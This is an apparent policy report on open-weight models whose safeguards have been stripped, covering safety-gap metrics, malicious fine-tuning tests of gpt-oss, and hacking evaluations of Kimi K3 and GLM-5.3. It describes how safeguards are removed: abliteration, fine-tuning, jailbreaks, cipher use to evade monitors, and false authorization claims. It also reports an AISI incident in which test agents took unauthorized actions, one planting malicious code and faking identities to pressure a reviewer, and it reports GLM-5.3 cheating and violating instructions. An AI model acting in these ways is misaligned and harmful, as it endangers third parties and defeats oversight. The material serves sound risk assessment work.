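Nearly all of these tests ask for a short answer or a single decision, whereas some of the most worrying uses of an evil twin involve an agent that works by itself for hours. Small losses in capability could matter much more in those uses. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task 61% of the time. At 97% per step, it will finish only 22% of the time. A two-point drop that would look like noise on an exam would therefore eliminate most of the attacker's successes. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect.

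In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to an agent based on a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Under nine jailbreaks, its score fell by an average of 40%, compared with drops of 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on short questions. An earlier study of jailbroken agents, which Nikolić and colleagues discuss, found little loss, but it used only one jailbreak.

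The 40% figure is good evidence that short questions are a poor guide to how an agent will perform, but not that an unguarded copy would make a poor agent. The helpful-only model had no refusals for the jailbreaks to overcome, so the jailbreaks themselves caused the whole loss. Several of them made the agent work in cipher to hide from a monitor, but an attacker who runs a copy on a private machine has no monitor to hide from. To measure how removing the safeguards affects an agent's performance, researchers would have to give the same long, harmless tasks to the guarded and unguarded versions of a model, and this experiment did not include the guarded version.

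A well-made copy knows about as much as the original, whichever method its maker used. The best fine-tuned copies also seem to reason about as well as the original, but abliterated copies, which are easier to make, seem to reason less well. That copies match the original on long tasks remains an assumption, though a sensible one for a developer to make before an irreversible release.

The evil twin argument would still hold if the copy were somewhat worse than the original. Even under jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 did better on average than an unimpeded Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model, on all five of Zhu and colleagues' tests. A loss of 10% or 20% may leave a copy about as capable as the previous generation of models. If models keep improving, a loss of that size would only delay when an unguarded copy reaches a given level of skill.

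## How to test a model as its worst user would have it

If a well-made copy keeps most of the original's ability, a developer can estimate what the copy could do before an attacker makes one. Murphy and colleagues proposed the "evil twin evaluation" for this purpose in February 2025. The developer assumes that the model will cooperate fully with an attacker, tests it for dangerous skills before and after safety training, and attacks it in many ways, including by fine-tuning it.

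The developer should assume that the model will cooperate fully with a malicious user, even if all the developer's own attacks fail. If testers spend a month trying to remove a model's refusals and fail, they have shown that it is hard for them, but someone with a better method may try after the release.

### Why testing the released version misleads

A model can fail a test of dangerous knowledge because it doesn't know the answers or because it refuses to give them. The scores look the same, but only a model that lacks the knowledge stays harmless once its refusals are removed. For example, Wallace et al. report that the released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon because it refused to answer. A copy they had trained to comply and to be good at biology beat their human expert baseline of about 20%.

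Testing only the unguarded version doesn't show whether the safeguards work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards. A company most needs both results when its model has dangerous skills but refuses reliably. It might offer such a model through its own monitored service, but it should keep the weights private and be very wary of letting customers fine-tune it. If the model has no dangerous skills, weak refusals are mainly a warning about the company's next model.

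For an open-weight release, the test result that matters is the one without safeguards. If that result shows dangerous capabilities, Bowen and colleagues consider releasing the weights "clearly unsafe", however well the model refuses harmful requests with its safeguards in place.

A model without safeguards can be hard to obtain, even for the company that trained it. A developer may teach a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same stage of training, in which case it has no earlier helpful-only version to test and must build one. It also has to check that this version really complies. Bowen and colleagues point out that Meta's 2024 tests of hacking skills used models described as "without guardrails" that still refused. Refusals make such a test underestimate what the model can do, just as they would in a test of the released version, and the label makes the mistake harder to spot.

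### The safety gap

The most direct test would be to ask a model real questions about, say, making a bioweapon and have experts check the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI knew of no such set of questions and answers, and publishing one would be dangerous, so they measured knowledge and willingness separately.

For knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are mostly harmless, but they cover subjects that an attacker would need to understand. For willingness, they put about 1,100 openly harmful requests to the model and had an AI grader judge how often it complied. They then multiplied the two results:

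effective dangerous capability = accuracy on the proxy questions × rate of compliance

safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − effective dangerous capability with them

In an invented example, a model answers 70% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of the harmful requests, so its effective dangerous capability is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. After someone removes its safeguards, it answers 68% correctly and complies with 95% of the requests, which gives 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646. The safety gap is 0.646 − 0.035 = 0.611. The model's accuracy is slightly lower than before, but its effective dangerous capability is about 18 times as high.

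Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and concluded that the gap grows with model size in both families. The table below multiplies out their published biology figures for the copies they fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

| Model | Parameters | With safeguards | Without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
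| Llama 3 | 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

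(Rounding explains why some gaps differ by 0.01 from the values beside them.)

The Llama rows show why testing the released version is misleading. The 405-billion-parameter model looks almost as harmless as the 1-billion-parameter one because its safeguards make it refuse nearly everything, but it scores twice as high without them.

The trend has exceptions. The gap dips for the 70-billion-parameter Llama because that model complied with 18% of the harmful biology requests before anyone altered it. The smallest Qwen has a negative gap. It initially complied with 74% of the requests, and fine-tuning reduced both its compliance and its knowledge.

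These exceptions help show that the gap measures how much danger the safeguards hide, rather than how dangerous the model is. A very capable model that had never learned to refuse would have a gap of about zero, and a developer could shrink the gap by making a model's refusals worse. The "without safeguards" column is more useful than the gap for deciding whether to release weights. The values in that column rise steadily with model size in the Llama family but level off among the largest Qwen models.

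That column also depends on how well the testers removed the safeguards. An abliterated copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.73, higher than the fine-tuned copy of the 405-billion-parameter model. The larger model has more knowledge, but its fine-tuned copy still refused about a fifth of the requests. The researchers didn't manage to make a good abliterated version of the larger model, though a skilled attacker might have.

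### Problems with the measure

A model that answered every four-option question by guessing at random would get a quarter of them right on average. The formula would give it an effective dangerous capability of 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.25, even though it would be useless to anyone.

Subtracting the lucky guesses fixes this. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't have the answer, the share of questions it answers without guessing is (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75. The fine-tuned copy of the smallest Llama got 35% of the hacking questions right, so it answered about 13% without guessing. The correction lowers its effective dangerous capability from 0.21 to 0.08, but lowers the largest Llama's only from 0.54 to 0.43. The largest model's score is then more than 5 times the smallest's, up from 2.6 times, so the uncorrected formula understates how much size matters.

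Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure, like other tests that use harmless questions, overstates the danger if a model is worse at answering harmful ones.

More importantly, a model could do well on the multiple-choice questions and still be poor at giving practical help. A person trying to grow a pathogen has to work out why a batch failed without a list of possible explanations to choose from. To help, the model would have to get the details of what they did, identify the likely mistake and explain how to correct it in terms they can follow.

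The measure can also underestimate what an attacker could get a model to do. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* that their small datasets may not reveal everything a model can do, and they tried only two ways of removing safeguards. They also didn't try to make the models more capable, which a determined attacker might do.

The measure is therefore useful for comparing models cheaply and for showing that refusals hide a lot of what models can do. A developer can't use it to determine whether a particular model would help someone build a weapon.

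### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to answer that harder question before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace et al. imagined an attacker with skilled engineers, good systems for training models and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could also collect specialist data. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one a good deal further. A worst-case test should assume such resources, even though few criminals have them.

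The researchers tried two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. One removed the model's refusals. The other also trained it to be as good as possible at either biology or hacking. OpenAI tracks a third danger, AI that improves itself, but the researchers left it out because they thought the model was far below a dangerous level and a little more training wouldn't get it there.

The researchers then compared the altered models with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which represented what an attacker could already download. The other comparison was with OpenAI's closed model o3, which served as a reference point for the company's "High" risk threshold because OpenAI had judged it to be below that level. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

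For the biology tests, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3, which nobody outside OpenAI could download. They treated it as an upper limit on what an attacker might get out of the public o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Comparing it with gpt-oss is a fair way to measure skill, but slightly understates the open model's risk, because an attacker could use gpt-oss with much less trouble.

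The biology results were as follows.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how that experts rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long-form questions on making a biological weapon | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
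| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all that OpenAI tested |
| Average of four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

The troubleshooting test is the best designed of these. Biologists with PhDs wrote down procedures that they had used in the laboratory and that nobody could find online, so a model couldn't do well by remembering the answers. They then described what would happen if someone got a step wrong, and the model had to work out the mistake. The altered gpt-oss remained worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this.

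In SecureBio's tests, the altered model did about as well as o3, which is less consistent with OpenAI's conclusion that it was weaker. The difference matters little because OpenAI rated o3 itself below "High".

The extra training did very little to improve the model's hacking. Wallace et al. trained the model on security puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program, then tested it on professional-level puzzles it hadn't seen. Its score rose slightly, possibly by chance, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, none of the models completed an attack without hints.

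The original gpt-oss hadn't refused any of the hacking tests, so removing its refusals could not improve its results. Most of its failures had little to do with security, such as misjudging how long its tools would take to run or giving up too early on a good idea. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker using a private machine to search public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed in a company's network could not.

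These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. An attacker could already download a model that did about as well as the released gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

Wallace et al. admit that they didn't tune the rival open-weight models in the same way and so underestimated what those models could do at worst. This limitation strengthens the case for releasing gpt-oss, because if the rivals would also have improved with training, gpt-oss added even less to what attackers already had. More worryingly, it also implies that three powerful models were already public and nobody had published a comparable test of how dangerous a determined attacker could make them.

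The comparison with OpenAI's danger line has a different weakness, which is that outsiders can't see where the line is. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it had adopted 9. METR considered six urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of them. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

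METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that its staff could carry out in 14 working days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, although it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study.

OpenAI's method is still useful for testing newer models, but the study's reassuring result applies only to gpt-oss and the rival models of that summer. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has since reported that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, which gpt-oss could not do.

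### Who tests this way

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test closed models with some of their safeguards switched off. They did so in July 2026 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model about to become open-weight, was well behind the best American models at hacking. The institutes disabled the safeguards surrounding the American models to measure the most they could do.

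AI companies allow testing with a filter switched off because they trust the institutes as testers. This test is milder than OpenAI's because the model keeps its refusal training and gets no better at hacking.

Even this milder form of testing can be risky. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in July 2026 in which agents had open internet access and the companies' cybersecurity filters were off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

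AISI said its own choices had partly made this possible, and it is introducing live monitoring and tighter control of internet access. Testers who recreate an attacker's conditions evidently have to plan for the model doing damage on its own.

AISI's public tests of open-weight models have been less demanding than the evil twin argument requires. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models' safeguards barely interfered with the tests, but AISI didn't try any special methods to improve the models' performance, as an attacker with time and money would. AISI thought it had probably slightly underestimated their maximum performance.

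AI companies were inconsistent about testing models without safeguards when Bowen and colleagues reviewed the practice in March 2025. OpenAI had published results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models for help with weapons but hadn't said how often those versions still refused. Google had reported tests of Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on.

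Anthropic's finding about Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards shows why such tests are worthwhile, since a test of the customer version could easily have missed the danger.

Developers of open-weight models have the most reason to test this way, but they rarely report doing so. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, each from a different organization. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported tests of a deliberately altered version. The other nine families included models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and Z.AI. Some of their developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

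In a framework written with Tse and colleagues in November 2026, Z.AI called tests of a model's worst-case capabilities under hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". Z.AI also released GLM-5.3 in stages. Approved security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access, and it published the weights last. This gave outsiders a chance to find problems while Z.AI could still withhold the weights, but staged release does not replace fine-tuning the model as an attacker would.

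Developers have no standard procedure for such tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behavior under realistic tampering. Attackers can alter a model in many ways, and Casper and colleagues note that a safeguard may survive one kind of change but fail against another. Small differences in how testers carry out an attack can also change the result, and trying every combination would cost too much. Without a common set of tests, a developer could pick attacks that its model happens to withstand.

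Tampering tests seem too weak to set an upper limit on what an attacker could extract from a model, although Tse and colleagues describe them that way. OpenAI's researchers had a large budget and their company's own training methods, yet they still listed several ways a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. The limit can also rise after release, as people develop better tools for the model to use. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after such changes, but by then it may be too late to act on a bad result.

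Few small developers could afford a test on OpenAI's scale. Tse and colleagues suggest intensive testing and outside audits for any release that surpasses the best closed models, and simpler checks for models well behind them. This seems sensible and is fairly easy to apply. Models rarely refuse questions on ordinary benchmarks in subjects like mathematics and programming, so a developer can use scores on these benchmarks to decide whether a model needs intensive testing.

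## Crime, terrorism and cyberattacks

A test like OpenAI's can show that an altered model has a dangerous skill. Whether that skill leads to more harm depends on what criminals could do without the model, and on whether they get a copy and use it. For crimes short of mass killing, it also depends heavily on whether criminals need an unguarded copy, since those whose requests an ordinary chatbot already answers have little reason to look for one.

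### Fraud, harassment and sexual images

Fraudsters can use a model that writes fluently in dozens of languages and keeps up thousands of conversations at once. Much of what they need doesn't look criminal. A polite email about an overdue invoice reads the same whether or not the invoice is real, so refusal training can't do much to prevent it. A copy without safeguards helps with the parts that do look criminal, such as a phone call in which the model poses as a bank's security team to get someone's password. If the copy runs on the fraudster's own computer, a company also can't cut off access by closing an account.

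The public evidence that fraudsters want models without safeguards is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News describes a cybercrime forum where one user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool for removing them. This is what the actor premise predicts, but we don't know whether the first user took the advice or whether any calls followed.

In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin judged in May 2026 that criminals' use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) had not yet significantly disrupted cybercrime. That is some reason to doubt that AI has transformed fraud so far, though AI could make many small frauds cheaper to commit without changing how crime is organized.

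Better crime statistics would be of limited help in measuring this threat, because fraud victims usually can't tell whether a model wrote the message they received, let alone whether that model still had its safeguards. A rise in AI-assisted fraud would support the premise that AI helps criminals, but it wouldn't show that they used models whose safeguards had been removed.

Removing a model's safeguards likewise removes a real but small obstacle to harassment. Guarded models refuse openly abusive requests, but an abuser can write a threat without AI. A model mainly helps them write more messages and write in the voices of many different people.

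Sexual images need separate treatment because they come from image models. The counts of stripped models on Hugging Face are of little use in assessing this risk, since abliteration is mainly used on language models. A stripped language model can write a sexual story or an extortion message, but it can't produce a realistic picture unless it also generates images. Image models have their own safeguards, such as filters that check requests and finished pictures. Developers can also leave sexual material out of the training data. Someone who runs an open image model privately can remove the filters, just as they can with a language model.

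The uplift premise is easiest to defend for fake sexual images. Making them no longer takes any skill at editing photographs, and a fake image of a classmate does harm as soon as its maker shares it, whereas a person who gets bomb-making instructions from a model still has to build the bomb. Sexual images of children are illegal in many countries even if a computer generated them.

Even so, misuse doesn't always require a model whose safeguards have been removed. WXXI News reports that people have generated deepfake sexual abuse images of children with popular chatbots that had their safeguards in place. It also found several accounts on X whose owners said they had used models without safeguards to make pornography, which may well have been legal. When a popular chatbot's safeguards fail, the company behind it can at least strengthen its filters and report the user, but nobody can do either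 for a model on a private computer.

### How readily models help with terrorism

In July 2026, the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which tests how readily models assist with terrorism. The group put almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist activity to 27 models, including two open-weight models with their safeguards removed. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that around a third of the answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

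The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they began with a refusal and then supplied the content. Someone who read only the opening sentences would have counted these answers as safe.

Presenting a request as research, with the same technical content, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Guarded models seem to rely heavily on what users say about themselves. They can't check these claims, and a terrorist posing as a researcher can send the same words as a real researcher.

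The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. This confirms that stripped models comply more often than guarded ones, but an attacker who is prepared to lie may gain less from one than these figures suggest. If the attacker put a request to three guarded models, each with a 42% chance of complying, at least one would comply about 80% of the time, assuming the chances were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because different models tend to refuse the same requests.

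Models with safeguards refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives, but only about a third of those concerning knives, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining firearms. Removing the safeguards therefore makes the most difference for explosives and gives little extra help to someone planning a knife attack.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative minimum because it asked each question once, in English, and covered only 26 of the 151 types of misuse it had identified. More persistent questioning would probably have produced more compliance. But the overall figure of a third depends on which models and requests the researchers chose. The benchmark measures the help in an answer, not what a person could do with it, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of would-be attackers would succeed.

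*Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) cites two other tests in which models' safeguards also failed at meaningful rates. A 2024 study from West Point, the US military academy, put 2,250 requests related to terrorism and extremism to five AI platforms, and a 2025 benchmark used 3,840 test prompts.

In December 2025 researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots by posing as 13-year-old boys planning attacks. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that the chatbots enabled violence about three-quarters of the time on average and discouraged it in 12% of cases. Results varied widely between chatbots. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* reports that Anthropic's Claude refused in 68% of its responses and Snapchat's My AI in 54%.

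If ordinary chatbots help this often, an unguarded copy adds less to what an attacker can already get, which weakens one part of the evil twin argument. But the results also strengthen another part, because Claude's suggest that companies have room to make their chatbots better at refusing. As they do, an unguarded copy will offer an attacker more help that guarded models won't give.

### What terrorists have done with AI

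Tech Against Terrorism also tracks public reports of AI giving practical help to terrorists, other extremists and people who commit mass violence. It has recorded more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The published summary doesn't say whether any of the attackers used a stripped model. A link to a death also doesn't mean the person would have lived if the attacker had not used AI.

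The most publicized cases involve ChatGPT, a guarded model. The suspect in the 2025 Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas reportedly used it to look up publicly available information on explosives, ammunition and fireworks rules, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 886*. A 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). Court records show that the teenager also used it to research the attack. In Israel, prosecutors reportedly alleged that another 16-year-old asked ChatGPT about possible attacks before trying to stab an officer at a police station in Tira, according to the database's *Incident 1490*.

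None of these attackers seems to have needed a model without safeguards. Two used knives, and the Las Vegas suspect reportedly searched for information that was already public. ChatGPT doesn't appear to have given any of them technical knowledge they couldn't have found elsewhere.

The closest thing to a documented terrorist use of an unguarded model is a claim made in a chat room for Islamic State supporters. WXXI News reports that a user there said they had used an "uncensored" AI to research blowing up a skyscraper in the United States. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that monitors extremists, found the message. It is evidence of interest from at least one sympathizer, but not of a plot.

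The record of known cases is probably biased toward models with safeguards. When someone plans an attack with ChatGPT, OpenAI may hold the conversations, and investigators can ask for them. A chat with a model on a private laptop may come to light only if the police seize the laptop and the user hasn't deleted the chat. But police often do seize suspects' devices after an attack, so this bias can't fully explain why so few known cases involve models whose safeguards have been removed. If such models had been common in terrorist plots by mid-2026, more evidence of them would probably have reached the courts.

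Investigators could lose a source of warnings if attackers switched to unguarded models on private computers. DW reports that the Canadian province of British Columbia will sue OpenAI for failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who went on to commit a mass school shooting in February 2026. The lawsuit rests on the assumption that OpenAI could have noticed the activity and warned someone. Nobody would have been in a position to do that if the shooter had used an unguarded copy of a model on a private computer.

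Extremists still seem to use models with safeguards. Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of the counter-extremism company Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese AI developer) found supporters of various movements on Telegram exchanging prompts for getting what they wanted from chatbots and sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Those sharing subscriptions presumably either haven't heard of the free alternatives or find them worse.

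### Does AI change terrorism?

Glazzard and his co-authors accept that terrorists use AI but doubt that it changes what they can do. They group the factors that make a technology attractive to terrorists under its capability, how easily terrorists can get and use it, and the effect it achieves. AI is easy to use and makes some work more efficient, such as translating propaganda or researching a target. They find much less evidence that it makes anything new possible.

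They argue that terrorists already have plenty of propaganda but lack attention. AI lets terrorists make more propaganda, but everyone else competing for the same audience can make more material too. Supporters may also trust AI-generated propaganda less. This is a particular problem for jihadist groups, whose followers look to religious authorities and are unlikely to accept an algorithm as one.

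Glazzard and colleagues argue that terrorists rarely use cutting-edge knowledge in their attacks and more often find new uses for cheap, familiar things. In the 2000s, politicians warned about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and devastating cyberattacks, while terrorists were turning to knives and vehicles. As of May 2026, nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization.

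They also think that exaggerating the danger does harm. If security agencies devote money and attention to AI-enabled terrorism, they have less for other threats. Fear of terrorists getting weapons of mass destruction also helped governments justify invading Iraq in 2003.

Other specialists take a similar view of the present but are more worried about small gains adding up. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026 by the American think tank CSIS, expects terrorists to rely on commercial and open-source tools, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, another think tank, find that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but only moderately increases the severity of likelier ones, such as operational planning. They add that small gains in efficiency can compound over time.

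Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, agreed with nearly all of Glazzard and colleagues' reasoning but drew a different conclusion. If terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, available, simple and easy to adapt, then an open-weight model with its safeguards removed should suit them very well. It also has an advantage over any commercial chatbot, since no company keeps a record of the conversation.

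The reply is a good argument about which model a terrorist would choose, so it supports the actor premise. It gives much less support to the uplift premise, because a terrorist might well prefer a private, obedient model to ChatGPT and still carry out the same knife attack.

Hadley's case also seems strongest for small models, since the most capable models need expensive hardware or a hosting service that can keep records. A terrorist can't yet get a model that is cheap, completely private and among the most capable, although getting one will presumably become easier as small models improve.

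Hadley's better answer on uplift is that a model can do more than supply facts. Hadley conceded to DW that a determined person can eventually find most information, but said that AI makes the search faster and more complete for people who lack time or ability. A chatbot can also answer follow-up questions, and Hadley finds the idea of a "bomb-making coach" far more worrying than a manual.

Some of that coaching may be emotional. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research center supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told WXXI News that some stripped models responded to bomb plots with cheerful enthusiasm. He worried about the effect on someone with no other social contact. Klein said that AI in general can validate people's grievances and so move them toward violence faster.

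If this effect is real, an unguarded copy provides a type of uplift that a comparison with web searches would miss. The effect is also very hard to measure, because a person who discusses an attack with a model for months may have been heading for violence anyway. Glazzard and colleagues point out that radicalization normally depends on a person's social life, and that no study has shown how a chatbot could automate it. Guarded chatbots can be sycophantic too, so an unguarded copy would differ from them only in degree.

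Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI is unlikely to make attacks more successful or much more numerous, but that more attacks will involve it in some way. His prediction fits the evidence so far. If he is right, the number of cases involving AI could keep rising as more people use chatbots, even if AI causes no additional attacks.

### Kimi K3 and the simulated network

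The evidence for the uplift premise is much stronger for hacking than for terrorism. A model can break into a computer by itself, and testers can see whether it got in. In terrorism research, they usually have to guess what a person would have done with the model's advice.

The UK and US AI institutes gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 two main tasks when they tested it in July 2026. The first was ExploitBench, in which a model has to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. In the worst case for a victim, the attacker can run any code on the target.

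The second task was to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. The models started with access to the network and had to work their way through it.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws that let it run any code (of 41) | Average step reached (of 32) | Complete network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 | 11 | Not given |
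| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Best US models | 76% | 20 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

(The figures come from UK AISI and CAISI, apart from the American score on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's zero, which come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.)

An attacker who doesn't mind failing may care more about Kimi K3's one success in ten trials than about its average. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. With only ten trials, though, the true chance per attempt could be much higher or lower than 10%.

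The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in, and they limited the claim to such networks. The simulation had no staff defending it and no security software, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Its designers had also built in a route to the end. A real company's network may have no such route, and an intruder who sets off many alerts may not get ten attempts.

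In the tests, Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an exploit or an attack, so an attacker would not have needed to remove them, at least for requests like these. The US institute CAISI (2026) likewise found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits with its safeguards intact. For hacking, both models were therefore already much like models whose safeguards had been removed when they were released.

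This is partly because it is hard to tell which hacking requests a model should refuse. Companies hire people to test their security by attacking their networks, and these testers ask models for the same help that criminals do. A developer that blocked every such request would lose many legitimate customers.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in August 2026. The company had trained it specifically to find security flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The following month, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which concluded that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking capability available to malicious people.

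Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had considered too dangerous to release widely about five months earlier. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports 6% for Mythos Preview and zero for Kimi K3. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance.

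By the time GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, the best closed models had improved further. CAISI placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind them, and Anthropic said CAISI's findings broadly agreed with its own. But anyone could download GLM-5.3, whereas Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders.

The study also included two experiments that resemble real attacks more closely. In one, a researcher worked with GLM-5.3 over a day but gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The researchers reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers.

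In the other experiment, a smaller version of the model received public information about two known flaws and combined them into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a researcher's, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. An exploit for known flaws is less valuable than one for unknown flaws because anyone who has installed the fixes should be safe. But many organizations are slow to install them, and criminals can do a lot of damage in the meantime.

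These experiments are strong evidence that the model saves experts time, but weaker evidence that it enables amateurs to hack. Security researchers supervised the model, and they knew which target to choose and could recognize a promising result. Measuring how much the model helps novices would require comparing novices who have it with novices who don't.

Fasano and colleagues also tested whether attackers would need to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards to misuse it. The model refused a plainly malicious request, but when the researchers falsely claimed to have authorization, it complied 64% of the time. Another simple technique raised this to 92%. An abliterated copy complied every time. The same approaches failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

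Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards therefore made it more reliable for an attacker but was hardly essential. The added reliability may still help in an automated attack that runs overnight, when a single refusal could stop the work until someone notices. Kumari reports that abliteration cut refusals from above 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of three sets of harmful requests, while Tom's Hardware reports 6%. In one test, the stripped model identified the risks of an instruction and followed it anyway.

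The copy stripped of its safeguards kept broadly the same scientific ability as the original. This suggests that an attacker may lose little capability by removing safeguards, but a science exam doesn't measure hacking ability. Running the exploit tests on both the original and the stripped copy would be more informative.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for more regulation of powerful models, so it is reasonable to treat its choice of emphasis with some caution. But the capability findings have outside support. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular also saw the model succeed at multistage attacks. In separate tests, the model violated its instructions. This might be a problem for attackers too, since an agent that ignores orders could expose a covert operation.

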